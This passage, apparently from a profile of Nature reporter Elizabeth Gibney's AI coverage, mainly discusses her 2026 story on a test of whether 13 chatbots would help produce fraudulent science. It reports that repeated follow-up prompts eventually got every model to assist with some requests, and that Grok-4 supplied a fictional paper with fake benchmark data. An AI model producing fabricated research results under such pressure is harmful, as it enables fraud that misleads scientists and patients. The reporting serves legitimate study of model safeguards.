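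The investigation shows that the team can be critical of the journal after a failure. It is weaker evidence of how the team chooses which of the week's new papers to cover, where any bias would be harder to see. Gibney does cover plenty of AI work from elsewhere. The dialect study was a preprint when she wrote about it, and her 2024 story on an AI that learned words from a baby's head-mounted camera was about a paper in *Science*, *Nature*'s main rival. AlphaEvolve was described in a company white paper. DeepSeek's R1 had shaken the stock market eight months before the paper came out, and newspapers around the world covered the paper. Any science desk would have wanted the story, though another might not have used the word "landmark".

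### Chatbots and academic fraud, March 2026

Gibney's next big AI story, published on 3 March 2026, drew on a researcher's personal website. It describes a test of whether 13 language models would help people produce fraudulent or junk science. Scientific American reprinted the story as *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*.

Paul Ginsparg and Alexander Alemi, both physicists by background, had the idea. Ginsparg, of Cornell University, founded arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Alemi works for the AI company Anthropic but worked on this in a personal capacity. Submissions to arXiv had surged over the past few years, and the two men wanted to know how easily a chatbot could be made to write more of them.

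They used five classes of request, ranked by how malicious each was. The mildest came from an imaginary amateur who had ideas about gravity and wanted somewhere to post them. According to Alemi's website, a good answer would steer such a person away from arXiv. In one of the most malicious, the user wanted to open an arXiv account in a competitor's name and submit garbage papers to ruin their reputation. They then used another language model to judge how much each reply had helped.

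OpenAI's GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. The researchers also tried longer exchanges, in which the imaginary user kept the conversation going with replies such as "can you tell me more". In these, every model eventually helped with at least some requests, either by doing what the user wanted or by giving information that would let the user do it. The longer exchanges better reflect real use, since few people who want a fake paper give up after one refusal.

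Anthropic's Claude models resisted best in these exchanges. Early GPT models and versions of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, did worst. When a user asked Grok-4 for a machine-learning paper with invented results, it at one point supplied a "completely fictional" one, with fake benchmark data. The user can delete that label, so it offers little protection.

Anthropic's models came first in the ranking, but an Anthropic employee helped to conceive the test, and Claude Code, an Anthropic product, did most of the design and ran it. Gibney reports both connections but quotes nobody on whether they could have affected the result. A model may well do better on a test designed largely by a closely related model, even if nobody intends it to.

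The other evidence she cites doesn't settle the matter, because it also comes from Anthropic. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 produced content that someone could use for fraud about 1 per cent of the time, and Grok-3 did so more than 30 per cent of the time. The tests compared a model released in February 2026 with one that xAI had already replaced. The finding that every model eventually complied is more reliable, because it reflects badly on Claude too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

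Gibney also asked Anthropic whether Claude would keep its lead, given that the company had weakened one of its main safety pledges the month before. Anthropic did not respond.

The story's strongest judgements come from two people who study bad papers. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey, called the findings a "wake-up call" for developers and said users could easily get round the models' guard rails. He partly blamed companies that make chatbots agreeable to keep people using them. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist in San Francisco known for finding manipulated images in papers, was not surprised. She pointed to the pressure on scientists to publish, which existed long before chatbots, and warned that fake data could distort reviews that combine many studies and, at worst, lead to misguided treatments.

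The story travelled quickly. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* (2026) summarised it the next morning and credited *Nature*.

### After March 2026

No AI story by Gibney from the second half of 2026 has turned up. *Scientific American*'s list of her reprints, which runs to September 2026, includes three AI stories since the start of 2025. The fraud story is the latest of these, and the newer entries are about physics. Her name is also missing from the IDEAS/RePEc listings for four issues of *Nature* from late August and September. She may still have written about AI in those months, because *Scientific American* reprints only some stories and *Nature* publishes some news only online.

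Gibney is one of several reporters who cover AI for Nature. In the same four issues, Miryam Naddaf and Richard Van Noorden assessed tools for detecting AI-written text, Davide Castelvecchi wrote about software that lets physicists program quantum experiments in ordinary language, and Matthew Hutson asked whether AI is making everyone think alike.

Gibney does not give her own opinion of AI in any of this work. The warnings about fraud come from Spick and Bik, and the praise for AlphaEvolve comes from Krenn. No first-person remark by her about the technology's promise or dangers has turned up on the *Nature Podcast* or elsewhere.
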